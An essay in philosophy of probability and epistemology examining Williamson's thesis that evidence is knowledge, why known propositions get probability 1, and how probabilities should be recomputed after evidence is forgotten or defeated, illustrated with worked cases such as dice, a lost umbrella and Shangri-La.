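# Evidence at Probability One, Evidence Loss and the Dogmatism Paradox

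## Knowledge, evidence and probability

The evidential probability of a proposition is its probability given a person's total evidence. When the pavement is wet and the gutters are running, recent rain is probable on a passer-by's evidence, even if the passer-by hasn't thought about the weather. Philosophers disagree about what a person's total evidence consists of. In *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000), Timothy Williamson answered that it consists of exactly what the person knows. On this view, everything a person knows, including what they ate this morning, has probability 1, the maximum. But people forget things they knew, and they encounter evidence against things they know. The literature on evidence loss deals with what the probabilities should be afterwards. A related puzzle, the dogmatism paradox of Saul Kripke and Gilbert Harman, is about whether someone who knows something may disregard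 the evidence against it.

### Conditional probability

A fair die has six faces, each with probability 1/6, so the probability of an even number is 3/6, or 1/2. Suppose the die rolls under a table, and a friend who can see it reports, correctly, that it landed even. How probable is a two now? The standard formula, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) gives along with its own die examples, is a ratio:

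P(A | B) = P(A and B) / P(B), provided P(B) is greater than 0.

The left-hand side is read as "the probability of A given B". A two is even, so "two and even" has probability 1/6. Dividing this by 1/2, the probability of "even", gives 1/3 as the probability of a two given even. Conditioning on "even" rules out the three odd faces and rescales the probabilities of the other three so that they add up to 1. The probability of a three given even is therefore 0, and the probability of "even" given even is (1/2)/(1/2), which is 1. This last calculation is trivial, but it shows why evidence gets probability 1 when we condition on it.

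It matters that B includes all of one's evidence. Williamson shows this in *E = K, but what about R?* with a number drawn at random from 1 to 100. The first piece of evidence is that the number is either 50 or an odd number below 50. Of these 26 numbers, 25 are odd, so the probability that the number is odd is 25/26. The second piece is that the number is either 50 or an odd number above 50, which on its own also makes the probability of "odd" 25/26. Together the two pieces entail that the number is 50, so the probability of "odd" is 0, rather than higher than 25/26 as it would be if their support simply added up.

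### Chance, credence and evidential probability

The same formula applies to at least three different things called probability. Chance is a physical feature of objects such as dice and radium atoms, and does not depend on anyone's opinion. Credence is a person's degree of confidence, which may or may not be reasonable. Evidential probability is how strongly a body of evidence supports a proposition.

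The chance of an outcome, its probability on the evidence and a person's confidence in it can all differ for a single throw of a die. For example, a manufacturing fault might give a die a 1/2 chance of landing six. Nobody knows about the fault, and the players know only that the die came from a factory whose dice are nearly always fair. On their evidence, the probability of a six is close to 1/6. One player feels lucky and is 90% confident of a six. These three values don't contradict one another because they measure different things.

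Williamson made the same distinction for scientific hypotheses, in a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes. A proposed law of nature may have a chance of 1 of being true and still be improbable on present evidence. Everybody may also be irrationally certain of a hypothesis when the evidence is strongly against it. So people's certainty about something shows their credence in it, which may differ greatly from its evidential probability.

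Calculating an evidential probability with the ratio formula requires an initial probability function that holds before any evidence comes in. Philosophers often call this function the ur-prior. Williamson describes his version as measuring "something like the intrinsic plausibility of hypotheses prior to investigation". He gives no procedure for finding its values, because he thinks it better to theorize with a vague but powerful notion than to wait for a definition. James Joyce doubts that evidential probabilities exist, while Andrew Bacon accepts them but argues that Williamson's account of them has puzzling results. The ur-prior is easy to specify for dice, since the faces are alike, but nobody can write it down for most questions of real interest. Any worked example therefore has to stipulate the starting numbers, although the arithmetic that follows is exact.

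### Evidence as knowledge

Williamson's thesis about total evidence, called E=K, is that a proposition is part of a person's evidence if and only if the person knows it. The argument starts from what evidence does. Evidence rules out hypotheses that are inconsistent with it, good hypotheses explain it, and the probabilities of hypotheses are conditional on it. Only propositions, which are true or false, can play these roles. For example, a suspect's story may be inconsistent with the proposition that there was blood on a knife, but not with the knife itself. The propositions must also be true, since a false one would be inconsistent with some true hypotheses and would wrongly rule them out. Finally, the person must have some access to them, because a truth that nobody has discovered is not yet part of anyone's evidence. Williamson proposes that this access is knowledge.

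The "if and only if" makes two claims. The first is that only what a person knows is evidence, however obvious something else may seem to them. The second is that everything they know is evidence, including history they have read and arithmetic they have worked out, with no special privilege for what they see or feel. The second claim gives every known proposition a probability of 1, and Zardini (2017) argues in *K ⊈ E* that it is false. If Zardini is right, some of what a person knows is not evidence, and nothing in the theory then requires it to have a probability of 1. Jessica Brown has attacked Williamson's position at book length from a related direction. According to *Fallibilism*, the review of her book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Brown's target is the view that knowledge requires evidence that entails the truth of what one knows, and she argues that its supporters have no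 special remedy for the problems they find in the alternative.

Thomas Kelly challenges the other half with the case of a woman who has a perfect hallucination of a bloody knife. She believes that there is blood on the knife, but the belief is false, so she does not know it. If she has formed no beliefs about how things appear to her, as people mostly don't, then she may know nothing that supports her belief, and by E=K she has no evidence for it. Yet she is surely better placed than someone who believes it on a whim. Williamson grants, at least for the sake of argument, that she has no evidence, but replies that she is using good habits of belief formation in unlucky circumstances, while the whimsical believer is using bad ones. This reply is coherent, but it has the drawback that a belief can be perfectly reasonable in the person who holds it and have no support from that person's evidence.

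Philosophers have not settled whether E=K is true. The subject here is what follows if it is. This matters largely because the thesis may lead to absurd advice about handling evidence, which would be a reason to reject it.

### Truth, and knowing that one knows

Most epistemologists accept that only truths can be known. *The Analysis of Knowledge* (2001), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example that nobody has ever known that 84 is a prime number, because it isn't one. Ordinary speech sometimes suggests otherwise. If a home team is far behind near the end of a match but wins in the final seconds, some people would say that its supporters, who were sure it would lose, "knew" it was going to lose. Allan Hazlett takes such talk at face value and concludes that the verb "knows" does not require truth, while most of Hazlett's colleagues treat the talk as exaggeration. A forthcoming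 article, *Proof that Knowledge Entails Truth*, describes the principle as among the most orthodox in philosophy, finds that confidence in it has begun to erode, and sets out to prove it.

If a person's evidence is just what they know (E=K), it cannot include anything false, because only truths can be known. When supporters are certain that the home team will lose and it wins, they have not lost a piece of evidence, because "we are going to lose" was never part of their evidence. They knew the score and the time remaining, and the probability of defeat given that evidence may have been 0.99, but it was not 1, however certain they felt. Discovering that a confident claim was false all along therefore differs from losing knowledge that one really had, and the two call for different corrections.

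Evidence can support a false conclusion even though the evidence itself is true. Suppose someone skilfully frames an innocent woman for a crime. Her fingerprints really are on the weapon, and the witnesses really did give their statements. A detective who knows these facts has only true propositions as evidence, and on that evidence the woman's guilt is highly probable.

People cannot always tell which propositions they know. Williamson describes a zoo visitor looking at a mule cleverly painted to resemble a zebra. The visitor believes that he has seen a zebra and that he knows he has. Both beliefs are false, and nothing available to him reveals the mistake. If he tries to calculate probabilities from what he knows, he will include "I saw a zebra" in his evidence and give it probability 1, even though he doesn't know it.

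The failure may run in the other direction too, so that a person knows something without being in a position to know that they know it. Philosophers dispute whether this can happen. According to the KK principle it can't, because anyone who knows something also knows that they know it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The KK (Knowing that One Knows) Principle* notes that this dispute follows an older one between internalists and externalists. Internalists tie knowledge to what a person can tell by reflection, so they naturally favour something like the principle, while externalists naturally reject it because they let knowledge depend partly on facts outside the person's view. Williamson rejects the principle, and on his view someone can apply E=K as carefully as anyone could and still misjudge what evidence they have.

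### Defeat and closure

Jack reads in *The Guardian* that Manchester United have beaten Chelsea. The report is correct, the paper is extremely reliable about football results, and Jack comes to know that United won. Shortly afterwards he reads in *The Times*, which he trusts just as much, that United lost. *The Times* has made a rare mistake. Moeller (2014), who adapts the case from John Hawthorne in *Defeasible Knowledge*, reports that most philosophers would say Jack no longer knows that United won, even if he stubbornly goes on believing it. His belief is still true, but on this view the further evidence has destroyed his knowledge.

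Philosophers call this defeat. The report in *The Times* is also misleading evidence, which in this debate means evidence against something true. If Jack had picked up the papers in the opposite order, the false report would have kept him from gaining the knowledge.

John Pollock distinguished two kinds of defeater, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning* defines both. A rebutting defeater is a reason to believe the opposite, as *The Times* gives Jack a reason to believe that United lost. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt that one's grounds support one's conclusion in the case at hand. In Moeller's example, Suzy sees a red object in normal light. A trusted friend then tells her, wrongly, that the lamp above it was red and would have made anything look red. This removes her reason for relying on how the object looked, but gives her no reason to think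 that it is some other colour.

Gilbert Harman thought that evidence a person never comes across could still prevent her from knowing something. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeaters in Epistemology* retells his 1973 example, in which Jill reads a true newspaper report that a political leader has been assassinated but misses a false denial that the leader's supporters broadcast on national television. Harman held that Jill does not know about the assassination. If he is right, E=K implies that a broadcast she never saw affects what her evidence is.

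Some philosophers think that defeat is much rarer than it looks. Maria Lasonen-Aarnio, and Hawthorne with Amia Srinivasan, have suggested that people in such cases may keep their knowledge. A possible explanation, which draws on Williamson's work, is that Jack still knows that United won, although it has become very improbable on his evidence that he knows it. The suggestion sounds strange, and its supporters need to explain why nearly everyone's first reaction is the opposite. But it can't be dismissed, because if Jack still knows that United won, then by E=K the probability that United won is still 1.

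Closure is the principle that competent deduction from what one knows yields knowledge. For example, someone who knows there are twelve people at a meeting, and deduces that the quorum of ten is present, also knows that the quorum is present. In *Epistemic Closure*, Alspector-Kelly describes accepting the principle as the default position, though Robert Nozick and Fred Dretske built theories of knowledge on which it sometimes fails.

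Jack's practical problem is what probability to use once he no longer knows the result. After reading *The Guardian* and before reading *The Times*, he knows that United won, and the probability of that on his evidence is 1. If reading *The Times* then destroys that knowledge, the result is no longer part of his evidence and its probability should no longer be 1, but the old probability does not determine the new one. Forgetting raises the same problem without any misleading newspaper. Ten years later, Jack may remember that there was a match but have no idea who won. If someone then offers him a bet on the result, he will need a probability for something that once had probability 1.

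## Computing a probability from everything known

If E=K is right, the evidential probability of a hypothesis h for a person is P(h | e), where P is the ur-prior and e is the conjunction of everything the person knows. Nobody could write out e in full, so in practice people use the parts that bear on h and hope the rest would make no difference.

Suppose Meera has left her umbrella at the office, in a café or on a train, and the ur-prior gives these places probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. A colleague searches the office and tells her that the umbrella isn't there, and she comes to know this. The café and the train had 0.5 between them, so the café now has 0.3/0.5 = 0.6, the train has 0.2/0.5 = 0.4, and "the umbrella isn't at the office" has 0.5/0.5 = 1.

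I​n real cases philosophers dispute where the numbers in the ur-prior come from, but what a person knows gets 1 whatever they are. The proof takes two lines:

P(e | e) = P(e and e) / P(e) = P(e) / P(e) = 1.

If e entails h, then P(h and e) = P(e), so P(h | e) = P(e) / P(e) = 1.

Each thing a person knows is a conjunct of e, so e entails it and its probability given e is 1. The proof requires only that P(e) is greater than 0. Truths never contradict one another, but theories that allow false evidence face an extra problem, as Williamson points out, because a person's evidence might then contradict itself and leave the probabilities undefined.

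### What the 1 means

The proof applies however Meera came to know about the office. She knows about it from a colleague, and it has probability 1, just as "two plus two is four" does. Many people find this hard to accept because a probability of 1 sounds like absolute certainty. But it is an evidential probability, not a credence. If she worries a little about whether her colleague looked properly, her credence might be 0.95, but the evidential probability is still 1 as long as the worry doesn't stop her from knowing. As with Jack's football result, the probability stays at 1 only as long as she has the knowledge.

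A proposition also doesn't get probability 1 just because its probability is very high. In *Knowledge, Credence, and the Strength of Belief*, Williamson (2020) describes Lottie, who holds one of 10,000 tickets in a fair lottery with a single winner. She knows that her ticket's chance of losing is 0.9999, bets accordingly, and forms no belief about whether it will lose. Her ticket wins, but Lottie was not mistaken, because she never believed that it would lose. Without that belief, she didn't know that it would lose either, so the probability of "my ticket will lose" on her evidence stayed at 0.9999.

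Infinite cases show even more clearly that a person may not know everything that has probability 1 on their evidence, even though everything they know has probability 1. If someone tosses a fair coin infinitely many times, the probability of at least one tail is exactly 1. Yet an endless run of heads remains possible, and a cautious person might decline to believe that a tail will come up, in which case they don't know that it will.

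### Evidence that comes from induction

Jeffrey Dunn argued in a 2014 article that Williamson's theory cannot allow a conclusion someone has inferred to then serve as her evidence. In his example, a woman wakes, sees light coming through the curtains and infers that the sun has risen. If someone asks why she thinks it is morning, she can cite as evidence the fact that the sun has risen.

Let E be "light is coming through the curtains" and A be "the sun has risen". Before she looks, each has a probability of 0.5, and the probability of A given E is 0.9. The inference from E to A is inductive because that conditional probability is below 1. When she learns E, ordinary conditionalization raises the probability of A to 0.9, its old probability given E. But if A has become part of her evidence, its probability must be 1. Williamson accepts that people gain evidence by induction and that their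 probabilities change by conditionalization as long as they lose no knowledge. Dunn concluded that Williamson's theory contradicts itself.

Dunn (2010), in *Bayesian Epistemology and Having Evidence*, kept the requirement that evidence have probability 1 but defended a different account of what evidence people have, based on reliability. The objection is about how a conclusion that is only probable could ever become evidence.

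Williamson, in *Knowledge-First Inferential Evidence* (2023), replies that the woman learns two things at different times, because inference takes time, especially just after waking. At first she knows only that there is light, and she may not have thought about the sun. A few seconds later she draws the conclusion and comes to know that too.

| Stage | What she knows | Probability of E | Probability of A |
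|---|---|---|---|
| Before looking | neither E nor A | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| On seeing the light | E | 1 | 0.9 |
| After the inference | E and A | 1 | 1 |

The ratio formula gives every number in the table. The probability of "A and E" is 0.9 × 0.5, or 0.45. Dividing that by 0.5, the probability of E, gives the 0.9 in the second row. In the third row she conditions on "A and E" itself, so the result is 0.45/0.45, or 1. The rows don't contradict one another, and if she learns both facts at once, she skips the second row.

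Dunn had considered a similar answer and called the last change "completely mysterious". Seeing the light brought the probability of A only to 0.9, and nothing else came in from outside to account for the other 0.1. Williamson answers that new evidence needn't come from outside. Suppose a man sees a woman who looks vaguely familiar, and some minutes after leaving he realizes that she was John's sister. He has learned something without seeing anything new. He couldn't have worked out in advance that anyone with such a face would be John's sister, because recognizing a face depends on cues too subtle to imagine.

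Another of Williamson's cases involves the white smoke that signals the election of a pope. Someone who knows the convention sees the smoke and comes to know that there is a new pope, even though its probability given the smoke was slightly below 1. If a disaffected guard who thought the cardinals were still voting had released the smoke, the onlooker would have formed the same belief without having knowledge. The onlooker's knowledge therefore depends partly on favourable circumstances, which do not raise the probability of a new pope given the smoke.

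The reply removes the contradiction and explains in general terms how A becomes evidence, by appeal to an ability that the onlooker exercises in good conditions. But the probabilities don't explain the step from 0.9 to 1. A has probability 1 because it has joined the evidence, and so would any other proposition that joined it. There is also no rule for which probable conclusions can make this step. The smoke-watcher can go from slightly below 1 to knowledge, while Lottie, reasoning from the odds alone, apparently can't get there from 0.9999. We therefore can't calculate from E alone where A would end up. Kearl's *Evidentialism and the Problem of Basic Competence* discusses a related gap, in which two people share the same evidence but their different competences seem to justify different inferences.

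The final row of the table causes another problem, because A can now support further conclusions. Brian Weatherson (2024), in *Evidence*, considers inductions that reach only a short distance, such as those about what pigeons eat. Suppose a survey of every pigeon within three miles is enough to know what the pigeons in the fourth mile eat, but not those in the fifth. If the conclusion about the fourth mile becomes evidence, it seems to support a conclusion about the fifth, just as a survey of the fourth mile would have. By repeating the step, someone could learn the diet of pigeons on the other side of the world without leaving home. Weatherson concludes that people can know things that are not part of their evidence, so E=K is false.

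A defender of E=K could reply that the knowledge ends somewhere along the chain. This is surely right, but part of the problem remains. Once the fourth mile has probability 1, the calculation for the fifth does not depend on whether anyone went there to look. This seems to me a more serious difficulty for E=K than Dunn's, since separating the stages does not remove it.

### Old evidence

By 1915 astronomers had known for decades that Mercury's orbit shifts slightly more than Newton's theory predicts. Einstein then showed that general relativity accounts for the difference, and physicists have treated the orbit as strong evidence for the theory ever since. This is hard to justify on the standard definition of evidence, where e is evidence for h if P(h | e) is greater than P(h). If e already has probability 1, then "h and e" is as probable as h, and dividing by P(e), which is 1, leaves that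 probability unchanged. P(h | e) therefore equals P(h), so e is not evidence for any hypothesis.

Philosophers call this the problem of old evidence. Under E=K, it could affect all evidence, because everything a person knows has probability 1 on their evidence. If we measured support by current probabilities, nothing a person knows would be evidence for anything.

The solution is to let what the woman knows determine which propositions are evidence, but to measure what they support from the ur-prior. The first row of the table above can serve as the ur-prior. Once she has seen the light, her current probability for A is 0.9, and it is still 0.9 given E. But on the ur-prior, E raises the probability of A from 0.5 to 0.9, so the light is evidence that the sun has risen, no matter how long ago she noticed it.

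This explains why the orbit supports general relativity, but not why physicists became more confident in the theory in 1915. They already knew about the orbit, and that year they learned a piece of mathematics connecting it with the theory. Probability functions give mathematical truths a probability of 1 from the start, so learning one doesn't change the calculation.

The ur-prior measure also makes E evidence for itself, because the ur-probability of E is 0.5 and the probability of E given E is 1. The same holds for anything a person knows, unless its ur-probability was already 1. This sounds circular, and Jessica Brown's critique of Williamson relies heavily on it. Williamson accepts it as a limiting case of a simple rule, and compares it with allowing an axiom to count as a one-line proof of itself. It does no harm as long as nobody uses it to explain how a person knows something. The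 woman can't answer "How do you know that there's light coming in?" by saying that there's light coming in, because she has to know it before it can be evidence for anything, including itself.

### Bets on what one knows

The best-known objection to probabilities of 1 is that they make foolish bets look worth taking. *How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Love Probability 1* (Greco 2015) introduces it with a person who knows from a computer clock that it is 9:55. Someone offers them a bet that pays a penny if it is 9:55 and kills them if it isn't. The usual way to value a bet is to multiply the value of each outcome by its probability and add the results. Here the penny is multiplied by 1 and death by 0, so the bet is worth a penny, however bad the loss would be. *Decisions and Higher-Order Knowledge* (2017) calls this the prodigality problem, a name from earlier work by Greco.

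The stakes needn't be high. In *Interests*, Weatherson (2024) imagines a game in which Anisa picks one of two sentences and wins $50 if she correctly says whether it is true. The sentences are "two plus two equals four" and "the Battle of Agincourt took place in 1415", which she knows from a reliable history book. If both have probability 1, both choices are worth $50 and she has no reason to prefer either. But choosing the sentence about the battle looks irrational, since books contain mistakes and she gets no extra money for taking the risk.

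One reply is that evidential probabilities measure how strongly the evidence supports a claim, and don't determine which bets someone should accept. Williamson describes believing something as being disposed to rely on it when deciding what to do, and notes that people may be less willing to rely on it as the stakes rise. There may be nothing a person would stake everything on. So someone can know what time it is, have evidence that gives it probability 1, and still turn down the bet.

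What number should the person use instead? In *Knowledge, Bets and Interests*, Weatherson (2012) holds that a decision-maker may leave a possibility out of a decision problem exactly when they know that it doesn't obtain. If that is right, someone who knows the time may leave out the possibility that the clock is wrong, and then nothing counts against the bet. Weatherson also thinks that people who know a fact but refuse to bet on it end up saying odd things. Chamari declines a disastrous bet on the date of Agincourt. She says the battle was in 1415, but when asked why she won't bet, she has to say that it might not have been. "It was in 1415, but it might not have been" is hard to make sense of as one person's considered view.

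*Decisions and Higher-Order Knowledge* gives the more specific answer that when more important goods are at stake, one needs higher-order knowledge, such as knowing that one knows. Someone who knows the time without knowing that they know it might know enough to catch a bus, but not enough to stake a life on it. A few philosophers might accept that taking the bet is rational and add that it reveals a terrible character, but I doubt this will persuade many people.

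Weatherson thinks the offer of a bet can change a person's evidence. Suppose a bet on p wins 1 unit or loses 100, and the rest of the person's evidence gives p a probability of 0.9. If p is part of the evidence, the bet is worth 1. If it isn't, the bet is worth 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 100, or −9.1. Weatherson's rule for simple cases is to average the two, which gives −4.05. This is worse than the 0 from declining, so p is not part of the person's evidence and they should decline. If the possible loss is only 15, the two values are 1 and −0.6 and their average is 0.2, so p remains part of the evidence.

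Weatherson says that the averaging is barely better than arbitrary on its own, and defends it with an argument from game theory. Weatherson models the situation as a game between the person, who chooses whether to bet, and an ideal interpreter, who assigns the person whatever evidence would make that choice rational. It is a stable outcome for the person to take the bet and the interpreter to include p in the evidence, and also for the person to decline and the interpreter to leave p out. Weatherson argues that because people are never quite sure what their evidence is, they should settle on the less risky of these outcomes, which is the one the average picks out.

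On this theory, someone can lose evidence because of an offer and regain it when the offer is withdrawn, without learning anything new about p in between. Weatherson admits that this is counterintuitive, but argues that every answer to these cases has some counterintuitive consequence. The theory also doesn't help E=K as it stands, because it allows a person's evidence to differ from their knowledge. A defender of E=K would instead have to say that the stakes affect knowledge, and therefore evidence.

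Greco defends probability 1 for belief rather than for evidence, but hopes that much of the argument carries over to knowledge and evidential support. On this view, people can't keep track of every possibility, so they rule most of them out and divide their confidence among the rest. Anything true in all the remaining possibilities gets a credence of 1, but which possibilities remain depends on the situation. For example, a friend says that a party starts at eight, and the listener believes it with credence 1. Then the listener remembers that it is a surprise party, where arriving late would spoil everything. The listener now considers the possibility that the friend is wrong, so the credence drops below 1 and it makes sense to check the invitation. *Belief Is Credence One (In Context)* also combines credence 1 for belief with degrees of belief that vary with context.

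This seems to describe how sensible people behave. But a reckless person might keep ignoring the possibility that the clock is wrong, hold a credence of 1, and take the bet. Criticizing that person requires a standard for which possibilities people ought to take seriously, as well as a description of which ones they actually take seriously.

### The rule against 0 and 1

A simpler way to avoid these bets is never to give an empirical claim a probability of 1. The statistician Dennis Lindley recommended keeping 0 and 1 for matters of logic, and called this Cromwell's rule after Oliver Cromwell, who in 1650 begged the Church of Scotland to "think it possible you may be mistaken". Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about rationality and artificial intelligence, makes a similar case in the essay *0 and 1 Are Not Probabilities* by turning probabilities into odds. A probability of 0.9 is odds of 9 to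 1, and 0.999 is odds of 999 to 1, but no finite odds correspond to a probability of 1.

The rule is attractive mainly because it keeps people able to learn. Suppose h has a probability of 0.999, and then something happens that is 10,000 times more likely if h is false than if h is true. The odds on h fall from 999:1 to about 0.1:1, which is a probability of about 0.09. But if h has a probability of 1, "h and e" is as probable as e. P(h | e) is therefore 1 for any e with a probability above 0, so ordinary conditionalization on e leaves h at 1.

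Ordinary conditionalization also gives new evidence probability 1. Meera began by giving all three places some probability, as Cromwell's rule requires. When she updated on her colleague's report, the probability of the office went to 0 and that of "not the office" went to 1. Williamson points out that if every possibility starts with some probability, any such update that changes the probabilities leaves at least one possibility with none. Someone who always keeps to Cromwell's rule therefore can't learn by ordinary conditionalization. They need a different updating rule, such as Richard Jeffrey's, which doesn't require evidence to be certain.

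Making the evidence more guarded doesn't help. Meera could update on "my colleague said that it isn't there" rather than "it isn't there", but then the guarded version gets probability 1. Greco notes that with enough at stake, people can come to doubt which words they heard, or even which words they thought they heard. Greco also questions whether never assigning probability 1 makes sense as an ideal. Someone who met this ideal would never rule out a possibility or need to add a new one, so they would need a probability in advance for every theory that anyone could ever think of, and there may be no set of all possible theories.

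Cromwell's rule is much easier to defend if it applies only to the ur-prior. If P gave "the umbrella is at the office" a probability of 0, Meera could find it on her desk and have no way to calculate probabilities from what she then knew. A supporter of E=K can accept the rule in this form, except in infinite cases such as the endless run of heads. The calculation gives "not the office" a probability of 1 only relative to what Meera knows at the time. If her knowledge is different tomorrow, she starts again from P, which gives "not the office" a probability of 0.5.

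## Recomputing after evidence is forgotten

Suppose the friend who can see the die under the table tells Lena that it landed even. She comes to know this, so a six has probability 1/3 on her evidence, but she never sees the die. A week later she has forgotten what her friend said, though she remembers the roll. The probability of a six should presumably be 1/6 again. Ordinary conditionalization, which sets a hypothesis's new probability to its old probability given the new evidence, can't produce this change.

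### Why a probability of 1 never comes down

The case for Cromwell's rule relied on the fact that ordinary conditionalization never lowers a probability of 1. To prove it, let k be any proposition with a probability of 1, such as "the die landed even", and let e be any new evidence with a probability above 0. Either k is true along with e or it isn't, so

P(e) = P(k and e) + P(not-k and e).

The last term can't be greater than P(not-k), which is 0. It is therefore 0 as well, which makes P(k and e) equal to P(e). By the ratio formula,

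P(k | e) = P(k and e) / P(e) = P(e) / P(e) = 1.

Since k still has probability 1 after the update, the same proof applies to every later piece of evidence. Evidence with probability 0 can't lower k's probability either, because the formula would require dividing by 0.

Telling Lena that she no longer remembers what her friend said doesn't help, because that statement has a probability above 0, and conditioning on it leaves "even" at 1.

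Lena will go on learning after she forgets, and each time ordinary conditionalization starts from her old probabilities, which still include a certainty she no longer has any basis for. This is a problem even if, as a defender could fairly say, the rule was meant to cover only learning and not forgetting.

### Starting again from the ur-prior

Williamson proposed a different rule in "Conditionalizing on Knowledge" (1998) and again in *Knowledge and Its Limits*, where he labelled it ECOND. It is now usually called ur-prior conditionalization. The probability of h at a time t is

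P(h | everything the person knows at t),

where P is the ur-prior. Yesterday's probabilities don't appear in the formula. People lose knowledge as well as gain it, and for this reason Williamson denies that evidential probabilities change only by ordinary conditionalization. The rule covers knowledge that counter-evidence destroys as well as knowledge that someone forgets, and it is not the only rule that lets a probability fall from 1 (Michael Titelbaum has developed another).

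In Lena's case, the ur-prior gives each face a probability of 1/6. Once she has forgotten the report, nothing she knows favours any face, so the probability of a six is 1/6 and the probability of "even" has fallen from 1 to 1/2.

The two rules always agree when a person loses no knowledge. Suppose someone's total evidence is e, and they then learn n and forget nothing. Ordinary conditionalization starts from the probabilities given e and conditions them on n:

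P(h and n | e) / P(n | e) = [P(h and n and e) / P(e)] / [P(n and e) / P(e)] = P(h and n and e) / P(n and e).

The two P(e) terms cancel, leaving P(h | n and e), which ur-prior conditionalization gives directly. Suppose Lena still remembers the first report and also learns that the number is greater than three. Under the ordinary rule, she starts with 1/3 each for two, four and six, rules out the two, and gets 1/2 for a six. Under ur-prior conditionalization, she starts with all six faces, keeps only the four and the six, and again gets 1/2.

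If she then forgets "even" but remembers "greater than three", the faces left are four, five and six, and the probability of a six is 1/3. Going back to the 1/6 she had before her friend said anything would be a mistake, because it would ignore the fact she still remembers.

People often forget a fact and keep some trace of it. Perhaps Lena can't recall the report but remembers that it pleased her. Suppose there was a 0.8 probability of her being pleased if the number was even, and 0.2 if it was odd. The probability of "even" given that she was pleased is

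(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8,

and the probability of a six is a third of that, or about 0.27. To apply the rule properly, she has to take account of everything she still knows, including how she felt.

### The forgotten dinner and Shangri-La

Talbott (1991), in *Two principles of Bayesian epistemology*, illustrates the problem with a forgotten meal. One evening in March 1989, Talbott is certain of having just eaten spaghetti for dinner. A year later, Talbott has forgotten the meal and remembers only roughly how often spaghetti was on the menu. If it was about one evening in ten, the sensible probability for spaghetti on that date is about 0.1. Ur-prior conditionalization gives this answer, while ordinary conditionalization keeps the probability at 1.

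The case is also a problem for Bas van Fraassen's reflection principle, which roughly requires people who know their future credence to adopt it now. In 1989 Talbott can predict that a year later his credence in having eaten spaghetti that day will be about 0.1, so reflection requires him to doubt that he ate it while the plate is still on the table.

Frank Arntzenius's 2003 example is stranger because nobody in it forgets anything. As *I'm certain that I went by the Mountains* retells it, the law of Shangri-La admits only travellers who, once inside, no longer know which path they took. The guardians toss a fair coin and send the traveller by the mountains if it lands heads and by the sea if it lands tails. At the gate, they replace a sea traveller's memories of the journey with false memories of mountains. They do nothing to anyone who comes by the mountains. The traveller knows all this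 in advance. The coin lands heads, and she walks through the mountains and passes through the gate with her memory untouched.

On the path, she was certain she was in the mountains. Arntzenius holds that once she is inside, her credence that she came by the mountains should be 1/2, because she would have the same memories if she had come by the sea. Ordinary conditionalization keeps the probability at 1, since she has learned nothing that counts against her having come by the mountains.

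What ur-prior conditionalization gives depends on whether she still knows which way she came. If she doesn't, the relevant evidence is that she seems to remember mountains, which was certain to happen on either path:

(0.5 × 1) / (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1) = 1/2.

If the guardians' procedure failed on one sea traveller in ten, the calculation would be 0.5/(0.5 + 0.45), or about 0.53, so even a slightly unreliable procedure would make her memories some evidence that she came by the mountains. But if she still knows that she came by the mountains, the probability is 1.

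| Case | Relevant knowledge afterwards | Ordinary conditionalization | Ur-prior conditionalization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lena: a six | someone rolled a fair die | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| Talbott: spaghetti on that date | about one dinner in ten was spaghetti | 1 | 0.1 |
| Shangri-La: the mountains, if she no longer knows | she seems to remember mountains | 1 | 1/2 |
| Shangri-La: the mountains, if she still knows | she came by the mountains | 1 | 1 |

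The law of Shangri-La implies that she doesn't know. But a law can't settle what she knows, and it is puzzling how she could lose knowledge at the gate when nobody alters her memory and she already knew about the guardians. One possible explanation uses the popular idea, which Williamson shares, that a belief is knowledge only if it could not easily have been false. On the path, she believed that she was in the mountains because she could see them. If the coin had landed tails, she would have seen the sea and formed a different belief. Inside, she relies on memory, which would have been false if the coin had landed tails. So the same true belief could be knowledge outside the gate but not inside. If this is right, E=K and ur-prior conditionalization together give Arntzenius's answer.

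Philosophers often use the case to support the general claim that a person's evidence depends only on what she is like now. Weatherson (2015), in *Memory, Belief and Time*, uses a variant of the story to argue against that claim. On Weatherson's view, people don't always have to infer the past from how things seem to them now, because they can retain facts about the past as evidence. This is plausible for ordinary memory, and one can accept it while still thinking that the traveller, who knows what the guardians do, no longer has the fact about her path as evidence.

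### Conclusions that outlast their grounds

Weatherson knows that the Chicago White Sox won the World Series in 2005, but was in Australia at the time, didn't see it on television, and doesn't remember learning the result. People know many things without remembering how they learned them. If this really is knowledge, then by E=K the result has probability 1, even though whatever report first supplied it is no longer part of the evidence. The calculation requires only that the person still knows the result.

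Still knowing something after forgetting the evidence for it is different from only feeling that it is true, and the probabilities differ too. Suppose Meera forgets that her colleague looked for her umbrella at the office and told her it wasn't there.

If she still knows that the umbrella isn't at the office, the probability stays at 0.6 for the café and 0.4 for the train. If she retains none of the evidence, the probabilities return to 0.5 for the office, 0.3 for the café and 0.2 for the train. But she may no longer know that it isn't at the office and still have a hunch that it isn't. Suppose she would have such a hunch with probability 0.8 if the umbrella were somewhere else and 0.1 if it were at the office. Then the probability that it isn't at the office is 0.4/(0.4 + 0.05), or about 0.89. Multiplying this by 0.6 and 0.4 gives about 0.53 for the café and 0.36 for the train, which leaves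 about 0.11 for the office.

Knowledge and a strong hunch may feel exactly the same to Meera, so she can do the arithmetic correctly and still start from the wrong evidence.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology of Memory* lists forgotten evidence as one of the standard problems about memory and justification. Dogramaci presents a version in which the original grounds were bad. Joe believes that coffee is healthy purely because he wants it to be, and he knows this at the time. Later he forgets where the belief came from. If the belief is now rational, Joe has laundered it by forgetting its source. If it is still irrational, we are criticizing him for something he can no longer detect. Someone else might have formed the same belief from a sound medical study and then forgotten the study, and neither of them could tell whether his own belief came from evidence or from wishful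 thinking.

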